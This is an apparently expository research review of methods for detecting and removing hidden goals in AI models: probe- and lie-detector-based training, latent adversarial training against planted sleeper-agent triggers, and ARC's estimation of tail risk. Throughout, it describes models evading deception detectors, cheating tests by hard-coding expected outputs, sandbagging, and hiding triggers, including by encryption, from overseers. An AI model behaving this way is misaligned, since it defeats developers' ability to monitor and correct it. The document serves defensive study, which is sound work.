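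It would need labelled examples, however. Harmful and dishonest answers are easy to collect, but developers do not have 750 examples of M pursuing a goal they have never seen. Training could also produce strange behaviour. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model said that a "bomb" was a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but it suggests the model had learned to avoid harmful content more than to recognise a request it should refuse.

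In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) got mixed results from two ways of using probes to make a model less toxic. When they trained the model to prefer one answer to another, probes could still detect toxicity afterward. When they trained it to imitate example answers, with the probe's score as an extra penalty, the model partly evaded the probe and did no better than with simpler methods. Distillation also trains by imitation, so this is a bad sign for adding such a penalty to amplification, although toxicity is a much simpler property than a hidden goal. Using several probes together helped only slightly.

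*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the detector's quality and the details of training. The paper's detector mostly responded to whether an answer was true, but it also relied partly on irrelevant patterns. The researchers were able to exploit these patterns with a handwritten answer, though they checked this on only one example.

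Most earlier studies of evasion had rewarded models directly for harmful output, so evasion might have appeared only in artificial conditions. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural setting, in which models wrote code that had to pass tests and sometimes cheated by writing the expected results into the program. When the researchers trained against a deception detector, a model either remained honest or became deceptive in a way that evaded the detector. One of the two strategies the paper distinguishes changes the model's activations, which would do the most damage to an overseer that relies on reading them.

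None of these models had a hidden goal, and the researchers could check success by looking at the models' answers. That wouldn't work for M, whose answers on every available query are already good. If the overseer's estimate fell during training, developers would have to find out whether M had lost the goal or the overseer could just no longer detect it. Inspections kept out of the training loss would help. But if they also stopped detecting the goal, M might have lost it, or the inspections and the overseer's estimate might depend on the same features of M's activations.

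## Perturbing the model's activations instead of its inputs

An overseer that can read M's activations can also change them. Suppose M checks for the factors of RSA-2048 and stores the result in a single activation, which determines whether M acts on the hidden goal. Nobody can write the query that turns this activation on, but an adversary with access to the network can turn it on directly and see what M does. The developers can then train M to behave well while the activation is on.

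*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes perturbing activations as a form of relaxed adversarial training. It calls the model in training the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Surgeon has access to the Agent's activations and searches for a change to them that makes the output bad. The Agent then trains with that change in place. Jermyn compares the changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can make the Agent think of hurting people even when the query is harmless, and training should teach the Agent not to act on the thought.

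The Surgeon can be much simpler than the model it attacks. It could follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, or try random changes and keep the ones that do the most damage. Jermyn wants it to resemble a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it many altered inputs, because a complex Surgeon might acquire a goal of its own. A simple Surgeon would also contain no copies of M, unlike the amplified overseer.

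### The objective and a network with one trigger unit

To write the objective down, split M at some layer. The part up to that layer, *f*, turns a query *q* into activations, and the rest, *g*, turns the activations into an answer. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations. With θ for M's parameters, *d* for the mismatch with the overseer's answer, and *R* for the largest perturbation allowed, the objective is

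min_θ Σ_q max_{‖δ_q‖ ≤ R} d( g(f(q) + δ_q), Amp(M)(q) )

The size ‖δ‖ is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the inner step (the max), the adversary holds M's parameters fixed and repeatedly moves δ in the direction that raises the mismatch, scaling it back whenever its size exceeds *R*. In the outer step (the min), the developers hold δ fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the mismatch. They then compute new perturbations, because the old ones may no longer work. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, uses 16 adjustments of the perturbation for every four updates of the model, with *R* = 6.

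A toy network shows why this can reach a trigger that ordinary training cannot. Suppose M chooses between a sound transit review and a harmful one. An activation *t* is 0 on every training query and would be 1 if the factors of RSA-2048 arrived. The sound review's score exceeds the harmful one's by 4 − *w*·*t*, where the weight *w* starts at 8, so M gives the sound review with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(4 − w·t))

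On an ordinary query *p* is 0.982, and with the factors it would be 0.018. The slope of the loss −ln *p* with respect to *w* is *t*·(1 − *p*). Because *t* is zero on every training query, the slope is also zero, and ordinary training leaves *w* at 8.

The adversary can now change *t* by up to 0.75 in either direction. At *t* = 0, raising *t* increases the loss with a slope of 8 × 0.018, or about 0.14, so the inner step raises *t* to the limit of 0.75, and the probability of the sound review falls to 0.12. The loss's slope with respect to *w* is now 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.66, so the outer step lowers *w*. The table shows the probability of the sound review as these two steps repeat, with the rest of the network unchanged.

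| Weight *w* | Ordinary query | With the perturbation | If the factors arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The developers have disabled the trigger without the factors, and without ever raising *t* as high as the factors would.

Training could also have produced a worse solution. If M had learned not to respond to *t* up to 0.75 and to respond four times as strongly beyond that, its score difference would have been 4 − 32·max(0, *t* − 0.75). No permitted perturbation would then have changed the difference, but the factors would still have lowered it to −4 and the probability of a sound review to 0.02. A threshold can also make the inner step fail. If the original M had not responded to *t* until it passed 0.5, the loss would have been flat around *t* = 0, and an adversary that only followed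 the slope would not have moved *t*. It would have needed larger jumps or random starting points.

### Where to perturb, how far, and towards what

If the adversary can alter the last layer, it can more or less choose the answer. In Jermyn's example, a model must never output the word "kill", but a Surgeon with access to the final activations can always make it do so, however good the model is. Jermyn would therefore bar the Surgeon from the last few layers and rely on interpretability tools to check them. Close to the input, the adversary may have too little influence. Before M has checked the numbers in the query, the adversary would have to create activations that represent the factors, which might be as hard as finding the factors.

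The best place to perturb is after the check and before the answer, but developers do not know where M's check is. In the first large tests, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) tried different layers and settled on a fairly early one for language models, such as the fourth of 32. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) usually got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. Perturbing several layers seems safer for an unknown trigger, because any single layer might come before the check is complete.

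Nobody has a principled way to choose the size limit. Casper and colleagues say it is hard even to interpret a given size, and both groups tried a range of limits. Jermyn suggests starting with a tightly constrained Surgeon and loosening the constraints as the Agent improves. If the Surgeon always wins, it has too much freedom. Developers could also plant triggers in copies of M and look for a limit at which the method removes them, though removing M's real trigger might require a larger limit.

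Some ways of keeping perturbations realistic could prevent the adversary from activating the trigger. Casper and colleagues clipped altered activations to the range seen in the current batch of ordinary inputs, to keep the adversary from pushing them into an irrelevant region. If M's trigger activation has to rise above its values on ordinary queries, clipping prevents the adversary from raising it far enough. Sheshadri and colleagues tried scaling the limit on perturbations to how much the activations naturally vary in each direction. In the toy network, *t* never varies in training, so a limit scaled on training queries would not let the adversary change it at all.

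The developers also have to decide what the adversary should aim for. An untargeted adversary makes the desired answer less likely, and it may succeed by turning M's answer into nonsense. A targeted adversary tries to produce a particular bad answer ã, so its inner step becomes

min_{‖δ_q‖ ≤ R} d( g(f(q) + δ_q), ã )

For M, the amplified overseer could write ã, such as a fluent transit review that leaves out a fatal flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues compared how well targeted and untargeted training helped models resist jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). Untargeted training did about as well as targeted training or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against two, though it reduced general performance less. So it helps to know what M might do. But a hidden goal could lead to many kinds of harm, and if M were trained only against dishonest transit reviews, it might still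 sabotage something else.

### Removing planted triggers without knowing them

Casper and colleagues planted triggers in three kinds of model, then trained each further on data without the triggers. They compared latent perturbations with input perturbations and with random changes to the activations. For text, they perturbed the input by altering the numbers that represent each word as it enters the network.

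Four of the image classifier's eight triggers were patches pasted onto the picture, and the other four were natural features that already appeared in some pictures. The researchers measured how much each method improved the best available trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on images with a trigger. Latent training improved them 68% more than input training did for the patches, but only 1.5% more for the natural features. This is discouraging for hidden goals, because a trigger such as "training has ended" resembles a natural feature more than a pasted patch. For a text classifier trained on the data that Ziegler and colleagues had collected to detect injuries, latent training's advantage was only 1.0%.

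In the third test, eight keywords each made the language model Llama-2-7B-chat produce a string of nonsense. Latent training removed these triggers better than input training with one set of clean data, but removed the same triggers worse with another. Every method, including random perturbation, entrenched the triggers at some settings. Casper and colleagues conclude that latent training usually gives better trade-offs but is less predictable and takes more effort to set up.

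Sheshadri and colleagues got much stronger results. They used five language models in which other researchers had planted keywords that switched the models from harmless to harmful answers. They assumed the developers knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not the keyword. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. In the latent version, an adversary altered the activations in four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and the model learned to prefer the harmless one anyway.

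A separate model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The table gives the averages for four of the models.

| Trigger | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after ordinary training | With trigger, after latent training | Without trigger, after latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
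| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

On the fifth model, ordinary training slightly strengthened the trigger's effect. After latent training, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was less than one percentage point lower than after ordinary training. When the researchers also trained on another team's attempted reconstructions of the keywords, the scores with the trigger rose further, but one model lost 2.3 points on MMLU.

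The keyword still lowers the score in every row of the table, so Sheshadri and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they say these suggest that latent training solves the problem posed by sleeper agents. Latent training shrank the gap between answers with and without the keyword by 87% to 89% in three of the models, but only by about half in the ILoveAppleJuice model. A smaller effect is not enough for behaviour that must never occur. The developers also knew the general kind of harm to train against, which M's developers might not.

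Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether latent training removes a capability or suppresses it. They trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on the same two examples up to 20 times. Models given latent training still regained 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% for models without it. The researchers acknowledge that their results support but do not confirm the hypothesis that the method removes the mechanisms behind a behaviour.

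### Results from 2025 and 2026

Language models tend to represent refusal along a single direction in their activations, and an attacker who subtracts that direction can make them comply with harmful requests. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that the training concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B-chat, although they had expected latent perturbations to spread it over more. After the training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how the model's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model.

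When the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the original model still refused 20% of harmful requests and the latent-trained model 17%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference may be due to chance. A model trained with perturbations at the input refused clearly more, at 38%. The latent-trained model resisted directions taken from other models somewhat better. These results are mild evidence against the fear that latent training makes internals harder to read, but they may not extend to hidden goals, because the training penalises those while rewarding refusal.

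By 2026 researchers were using the method mainly to defend models against harmful requests, and much of their effort went into making it more efficient. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that the method needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness, a less favourable account of its drawbacks than Sheshadri and colleagues give. The paper achieves similar robustness with a thousandth as many examples by training on abstract personality traits instead of harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes this training, in which the adversary perturbs the activations to make the model agree with an undesirable statement about personality, and the model learns to resist. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers another lightweight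 alternative to updating all of a model's parameters.

The work on traits may matter for hidden goals, because developers who cannot list the harms M might do could still train against general dispositions such as a willingness to deceive. But anyone can write a harmful request, so success against such requests does not show that the method would disable a trigger nobody can construct.

Planted triggers are an uncertain test. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the sleeper-agent experiments on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether ordinary training on helpful answers removed the trigger's effect depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted the trigger. Teaching the models to talk like pirates removed the effect more often, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. The researchers did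 not test latent perturbations, but the same check would be useful there. If later training can bring a trigger back, a good score immediately after the perturbations is weak evidence that it has gone.

### When a good model fails

Many combinations of activations never occur on any real input. Casper and colleagues see this as the method's main advantage, because it lets the adversary find failures that a search over inputs would miss. They want the model to resist tampering with its activations only so that it behaves well on unexpected inputs. The drawback, as in verification, is that a good model may fail on activations that no input could produce.

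Suppose a harmless M has one activation for "this design has a fatal flaw" and another for "an engineer has already fixed the flaw". The adversary turns on the second, and M approves the design. Approval is the right answer given what M now represents, but the training target is still the overseer's answer to the original query, which reports the flaw. Lowering the loss requires M to rely less on the second activation, which may make it worse at handling real repairs. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed in ordinary training without perturbations, which limits this damage but does not show which perturbations were unfair.

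A similar problem arises if M reviews transit systems for security. To spot sabotage, M has to predict what a hostile contractor would do. An adversary that strengthened the activations representing this prediction and weakened the others might get M to write the contractor's plan as its own recommendation. The developers could mistake this output for evidence of a hidden goal, and training against it could make M worse at recognising sabotage.

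The size of the change needed to cause misbehavior might help tell the cases apart. If a deceptive model already contains a complete plan for misbehaving and needs only a signal to start, a small change should be enough, whereas a good model should need a larger one. In the toy network, harmful and sound reviews become equally likely at *t* = 0.5 when *w* is 8, but only at *t* = 4 when *w* is 1. This comparison is fair only if changes of the same size are equivalent in both networks, which Casper and colleagues found hard to establish.

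*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* injected random noise into models that were hiding their abilities, to see whether their performance would improve. It sometimes did, but the improvement depended on how far a model had fallen below its original performance, whether or not it was holding back deliberately. A change in behaviour under perturbation can therefore be evidence of an unused ability, but it doesn't explain why the model wasn't using it.

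### Triggers with no convenient switch

The toy network has a single activation that the adversary can flip. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* pointed out that this activation might be very large when M sees the factors and very small otherwise. If the adversary could change each activation only slightly, it would have to alter many earlier activations that feed into this one. Finding the right combination could be as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

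The commenter suggested a budget that the adversary could use for a few large changes or many small ones. But it is hard to set a budget that suits every trigger. Suppose the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the activations. If the factors would raise one activation by 20, reproducing this takes a budget of 20. If they would instead raise 10,000 activations by 0.1 each, reproducing the full pattern takes a budget of 1,000. An adversary with a budget of 1,000 could reproduce either pattern, but it could also raise a single activation by 1,000, which would probably break a good model. Jermyn liked the idea of a budget and suggested making the Surgeon balance the size of its edits against the damage they do.

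Some triggers might have no switch of any size. M could encrypt its harmful plan and use the factors to decrypt it. An activation that represented "the factors are present" would then be useless without the factors. Ordinary training may be unlikely to produce this. Jermyn thinks encrypted computation is unlikely in models that aren't trying to deceive anyone, because researchers have found recognisable concepts in the layers of several kinds of model. He suspects, without much confidence, that early deception would consist of a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch that the Surgeon could find.

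Training on the overseer's verdict can reward M for becoming unreadable, and another commenter asked whether the Surgeon would likewise push M towards encryption. Jermyn agreed that it pushes in that direction, but hoped that M would instead become robust and learn to recognise that it should not act on a thought such as "kill people". M can escape detection without real encryption if its switch is slightly too hard for this particular Surgeon to find, like the threshold just above 0.75 in the toy network. A stronger Surgeon would find more such switches, but it must not become so strong that a good model cannot beat it.

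Like Hubinger, Jermyn thinks that developers have to act before the model becomes deceptive, so he would apply the method from the start of training. This assumes that deception develops gradually, with a stage at which small changes to the activations still reveal it. A commenter wondered whether more capable models might skip that stage, and Jermyn thought a sudden change was more likely in a system assembled from pretrained parts. In Christiano's experiments, M began by answering at random, so perturbations could have begun before M was capable of deceiving anyone. A pretrained language model, however, may already have the skills that deception requires when the perturbations begin.

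## Estimating the chance of failure without finding one

If an adversary tries a million queries and M passes them all, M's failure rate on queries of that kind is probably below about three in a million. It could still be one in ten million or zero, and further testing is a slow way to tell these apart. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC proposed calculating the failure rate from the network itself, so that developers could tell a very small risk from none without observing a failure.

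The first step is to stop thinking of the adversary as someone who finds particular queries. ARC treats it as a random process, D, that could produce many different queries, and asks for

P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), where x is drawn from D

The catastrophe detector C returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. In amplification, D could be the process the amplified overseer uses to propose queries, which would give a different query each time the developers asked for one. Even if none of the first million queries made M fail, the process might still have a small chance of proposing a query that would.

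ARC expects that methods for calculating this probability will supply the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs. Hubinger's penalty relied on the overseer's judgement of how likely M was to fail, whereas ARC wants an algorithm that calculates the probability from M's parameters.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case in which calculation works better than testing. Suppose the detector gives 1 only when an output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Developers could estimate the three rates with roughly three million runs, while waiting for one catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

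This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

### Why a deceptive model should have a higher rate

ARC's method relies on a deceptive M occasionally mistaking a test for real use and acting catastrophically, which a benign model would never do. M's failure rate on D should therefore be higher than a benign model's, even if it is far too low for any test to detect.

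The estimate can also be useful even if it is quite inaccurate. In the example above, a benign model might meet all three conditions only by coincidence, at a rate of 10⁻¹⁸. In a deceptive model, a single decision to cause harm would bring about all three. If the deceptive model misjudged one query in a trillion, its rate would be 10⁻¹², and an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand would still distinguish the two models. But the estimator has to detect that one decision causes all three conditions. If it treats them as independent, it may estimate 10⁻¹⁸ for both models.

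The argument also requires that D can produce a query that would fool M. A model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 is hardly ever fooled. Random misbehavior is easier to handle, because the model fails as often on D as in deployment.

### Passing a mean and covariance through the network

ARC's simplest method describes the activations at each layer with a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many variables. A mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair specify it completely. The covariance measures how far two activations rise and fall together. The calculation runs as follows:

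1. Treat M and the detector C as one long network with layers f₀, f₁ and so on.
2. Describe the inputs by a mean μ₀ and a covariance matrix Σ₀.
3. Work out the mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁ that the first layer's outputs would have if its inputs followed this Gaussian.
4. Replace the true distribution of those outputs with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and repeat for each later layer.
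5. At the end, read off the probability that the detector gives 1.

Step 4 introduces the error. A layer that only multiplies and adds turns one Gaussian into another, so it adds no error. Most networks also contain operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and their output is no longer Gaussian. Matching the mean and covariance gives the closest Gaussian by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it may still fit poorly far from the mean, where catastrophes are.

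A toy calculation shows how poor a bell-curve approximation can be. Suppose two independent activations each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network applies ReLU to both and adds the results, and the detector outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 6. After ReLU, each activation has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so the sum has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68. A variable that follows a bell curve with this mean and variance exceeds 6 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 75,000 times higher, because the actual distribution of the sum has a much longer upper tail.

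Now suppose training lowers the estimate by multiplying the sum by 0.8 before the detector sees it.

| | Gaussian estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| After training | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The estimate is even less accurate than before, but the true risk has fallen by a factor of nearly 200. So an inaccurate estimate can still guide training in the right direction, though developers would be badly misled if they took the number itself as reassurance.

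ARC would use the method in a contest like the earlier ones. The adversary chooses μ₀ and Σ₀ to make the estimated probability of catastrophe as high as possible, and the developers train M to make it as low as possible. Neither side needs to find a catastrophic query. Every input that D could produce has some weight, even if nobody has written it down, which is not the case in ordinary imitation training.

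A second method models the activations as a sum of features and assumes that the features' strengths are independent. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding recognisable concepts in a network. Ordinary autoencoders learn their features from samples, which are unlikely to include a catastrophe, whereas ARC's method calculates each layer's features from those of the layer before. However, it still selects the features that best describe typical behaviour. A feature for lethality might add almost nothing to that description even if it is essential for predicting a catastrophe, and ARC leaves open how to make the method favour such features.

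### Two flaws in modelling one layer at a time

ARC considers this whole framework fundamentally flawed, and gives an example of each of two problems.

Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, in no discernible pattern. The first layer of a network computes h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the true probability that the network outputs 1 is 1.

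After the first layer, the estimator has a description of x and a description of h(x), but h is too complicated for it to represent how h(x) depends on x. It treats the stored value of h(x) as a coin flip and the value computed at the second layer as another, so it estimates a 0.5 chance that they agree. The estimator makes the same approximation at both layers but treats the two errors as unrelated. To get the right answer, it would have to account for both layers doing the same calculation, which means modelling all the layers together.

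Modelling them together leads to the other problem. Take a function on N possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that it gives 0 on all of them and a 50% chance that it gives 1 on exactly one, and it is computationally hard to tell which. The reasonable estimate of how often it gives 1 is the average of the two cases:

½ · 0 + ½ · (1/N) = 1/(2N)

An estimator that models the network's activations with a probability distribution may be unable to return this number. A set of activations is consistent if some input would produce all of them. If the distribution includes only consistent sets, the estimate is the exact failure rate over some collection of inputs, which can be above zero only if a bad input exists. Since the estimator cannot determine whether one exists, it generally has to return zero.

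Allowing inconsistent sets would avoid this, but a network can check its own activations for consistency. Such a check would never fail on a real input, yet the estimator would predict that it sometimes fails. If M did something drastic after a failed check, the estimate would be meaningless.

ARC suggests avoiding this problem by tracking summary quantities, such as means and covariances, even if no distribution could have all of them at once. Christiano discussed a similar idea, pseudodistributions, in connection with verification.

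### A formula with three clauses

Even without these flaws, no method could give accurate estimates for every network. ARC explains why with a problem from logic. Take five variables that can each be true or false, and the formula

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

What fraction of the 32 possible assignments make the whole formula true? Each bracket, or clause, fails only if all three of its parts are false, which happens in one assignment out of eight. Each clause therefore holds with probability 7/8, and if the clauses were independent, all three would hold with probability

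(7/8)³ ≈ 0.67

The true answer is 20/32, or 0.625. The first clause fails only when x₃ is true, and the second only when x₃ is false, so they never fail together. The same holds for the other two pairs of clauses, because of x₄ in one pair and x₂ in the other. Each of the three clauses therefore rules out 4 assignments that the others don't, which makes 12 in total. Assuming independence underestimates the failures because it implies that some of them overlap.

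The error can be much larger. ARC describes a formula in which one variable appears in 20 clauses and satisfies all of them when true. If the clauses were independent, all 20 would hold about 7% of the time. But they all hold at least half the time, because the variable is true half the time. A hidden goal could have the same effect in M, since many apparently unrelated features of an output may depend on one decision.

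A formula with five variables has only 32 assignments to check, but one with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can always tell whether at least one assignment satisfies a formula of this kind, or approximate how many do. A network can compute such a formula, so a method that accurately estimated every network's failure rate would also solve this problem.

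ARC therefore asks only for an estimate of the chance of failure. Suppose M acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a formula F. If someone picked F at random, multiplying by 7/8 for each clause gives exactly the fraction of inputs that satisfy a formula, averaged over all the formulas they could have picked. That is a sensible estimate for F, even if nobody can tell whether any input satisfies it. But if training had selected F because many inputs satisfy it, the estimate would be far too low.

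In that case, though, training must have arrived at F somehow, using a limited amount of computation. ARC hopes to build the estimate alongside training. It would start by treating M as a random network, then revise the estimate as training changed M, using whatever information led to each change. ARC calls such an estimate competitive with the training process. The estimate should reflect any danger that training selected for, though it may miss one that arose by pure chance.

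*Competing with sampling* makes this more definite by conjecturing that, for any training algorithm, a second algorithm can track the training and produce an explanation of the finished network in about the same time. This would double the computation needed for training, which the post considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator has to use it.

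### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimates of this kind on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model giving its highest score to one particular next token.

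To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs from each source through each model. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple sampling would almost never have produced the event.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution *q* that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If *p* is the original distribution, each input that triggers the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose one input in a thousand from *q* triggers the event, and each such input is a million times as likely under *q* as under *p*. The estimate is then 0.001 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a billion. One method adjusted each position in the text separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random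 walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered together.

Quadratic logit decomposition, the main alternative to searching for inputs, used activations recorded during ordinary runs, just before the model produced its scores. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one of them along a direction that favours the target token. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

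Wu and Hilton scored each estimate *e* of a true probability *p* by

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better, so underestimates cost more.

Both versions of importance sampling beat the decomposition method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The version that adjusts positions separately worked best on the smaller models, and the random-walk version worked best on the larger ones. ARC had hoped that reading activations would work better than searching for inputs, but in these tests it did not.

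But importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that trigger the event, so it fails in the cases that matter most for hidden goals. Wu and Hilton describe a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit string. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen string, but we can estimate the string's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. Training M to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, whereas training it to lower the decomposition method's estimate could reduce failures that no search would find.

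The experiments were much simpler than judging a transit review. Every input consisted of independently chosen tokens, and every output was a single token, which developers could simply block if it were dangerous.

The scoring is also undefined when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the correction relies on the true probabilities, which developers would not have. They found that the searches often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The decomposition method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

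Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that allows zeros, and an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. The estimator starts with a population of typical activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies while keeping them realistic. It repeats this until the activations produce the token. If one in ten activations passes each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations determines which ones count as realistic, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how good that fit is.

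When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method beat the decomposition method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the decomposition method could win because it erred on the high side. Developers who want to tell a deceptive model from a benign one need estimates that differ between the two, so a method that overestimates both does not help them, even if erring high seems right for catastrophes.

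### Forecasting from smaller samples

A less resource-intensive approach is to measure how close ordinary queries come to causing a failure and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time developers try it may still have a probability of one in a million. If the harmful answer is a specific text, developers can calculate this probability from the model's output scores in a single run.

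Most of the risk comes from the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) often shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolated. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in *n* halves −ln Q(n).

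| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but could forecast about an 18% chance that at least one query in a deployment of 100,000 would cause a failure.

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In the wider set of tests, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest.

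They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, depending on the instructions that set up its role. The average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was fairly small on the questions for which developers would most need a forecast, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. The average error on those questions was 0.14, against 0.18 for the simpler method.

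The method's main weakness for hidden goals is that it needs a trend. The worst of 100 jailbreak attempts helps predict the worst of 100,000 because many attempts partly work. But if M answers every query soundly until it receives the factors of RSA-2048, its answers to ordinary queries don't get gradually closer to failure. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale.

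The method works somewhat better for a model that misbehaves at random. If the randomness comes from how the system picks an answer from M's scores, the harmful answer would have a small but measurable probability on ordinary queries. Developers would still need a good idea of what the harmful answer looks like. Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a warning that failures are getting closer.

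### Beating sampling on untrained networks

In 2025 ARC gave its research on estimation a more concrete target, a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that every network has a short explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure. Suppose it has a rough argument that the average output is 0, and then finds that 100 inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's algorithm should correct its estimate for only those 100 inputs until it has a structural reason to expect the same from the others.

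ARC first reported progress on problems such as estimating the average output of random networks and the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logic formula. It then published a full result for random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026), which extends the Gaussian method by tracking cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve. In the toy calculation above, a third-order cumulant would have captured the sum's longer upper tail.

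The researchers prove that, for a fixed number of layers, sampling takes longer than their best algorithm by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

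The advantage was larger for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to detect with similar compute. For example, if that compute allowed a million samples, sampling would almost always estimate a one-in-100-million probability as zero, while the algorithm could sometimes estimate it to within 30%. However, the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised them for the hardware.

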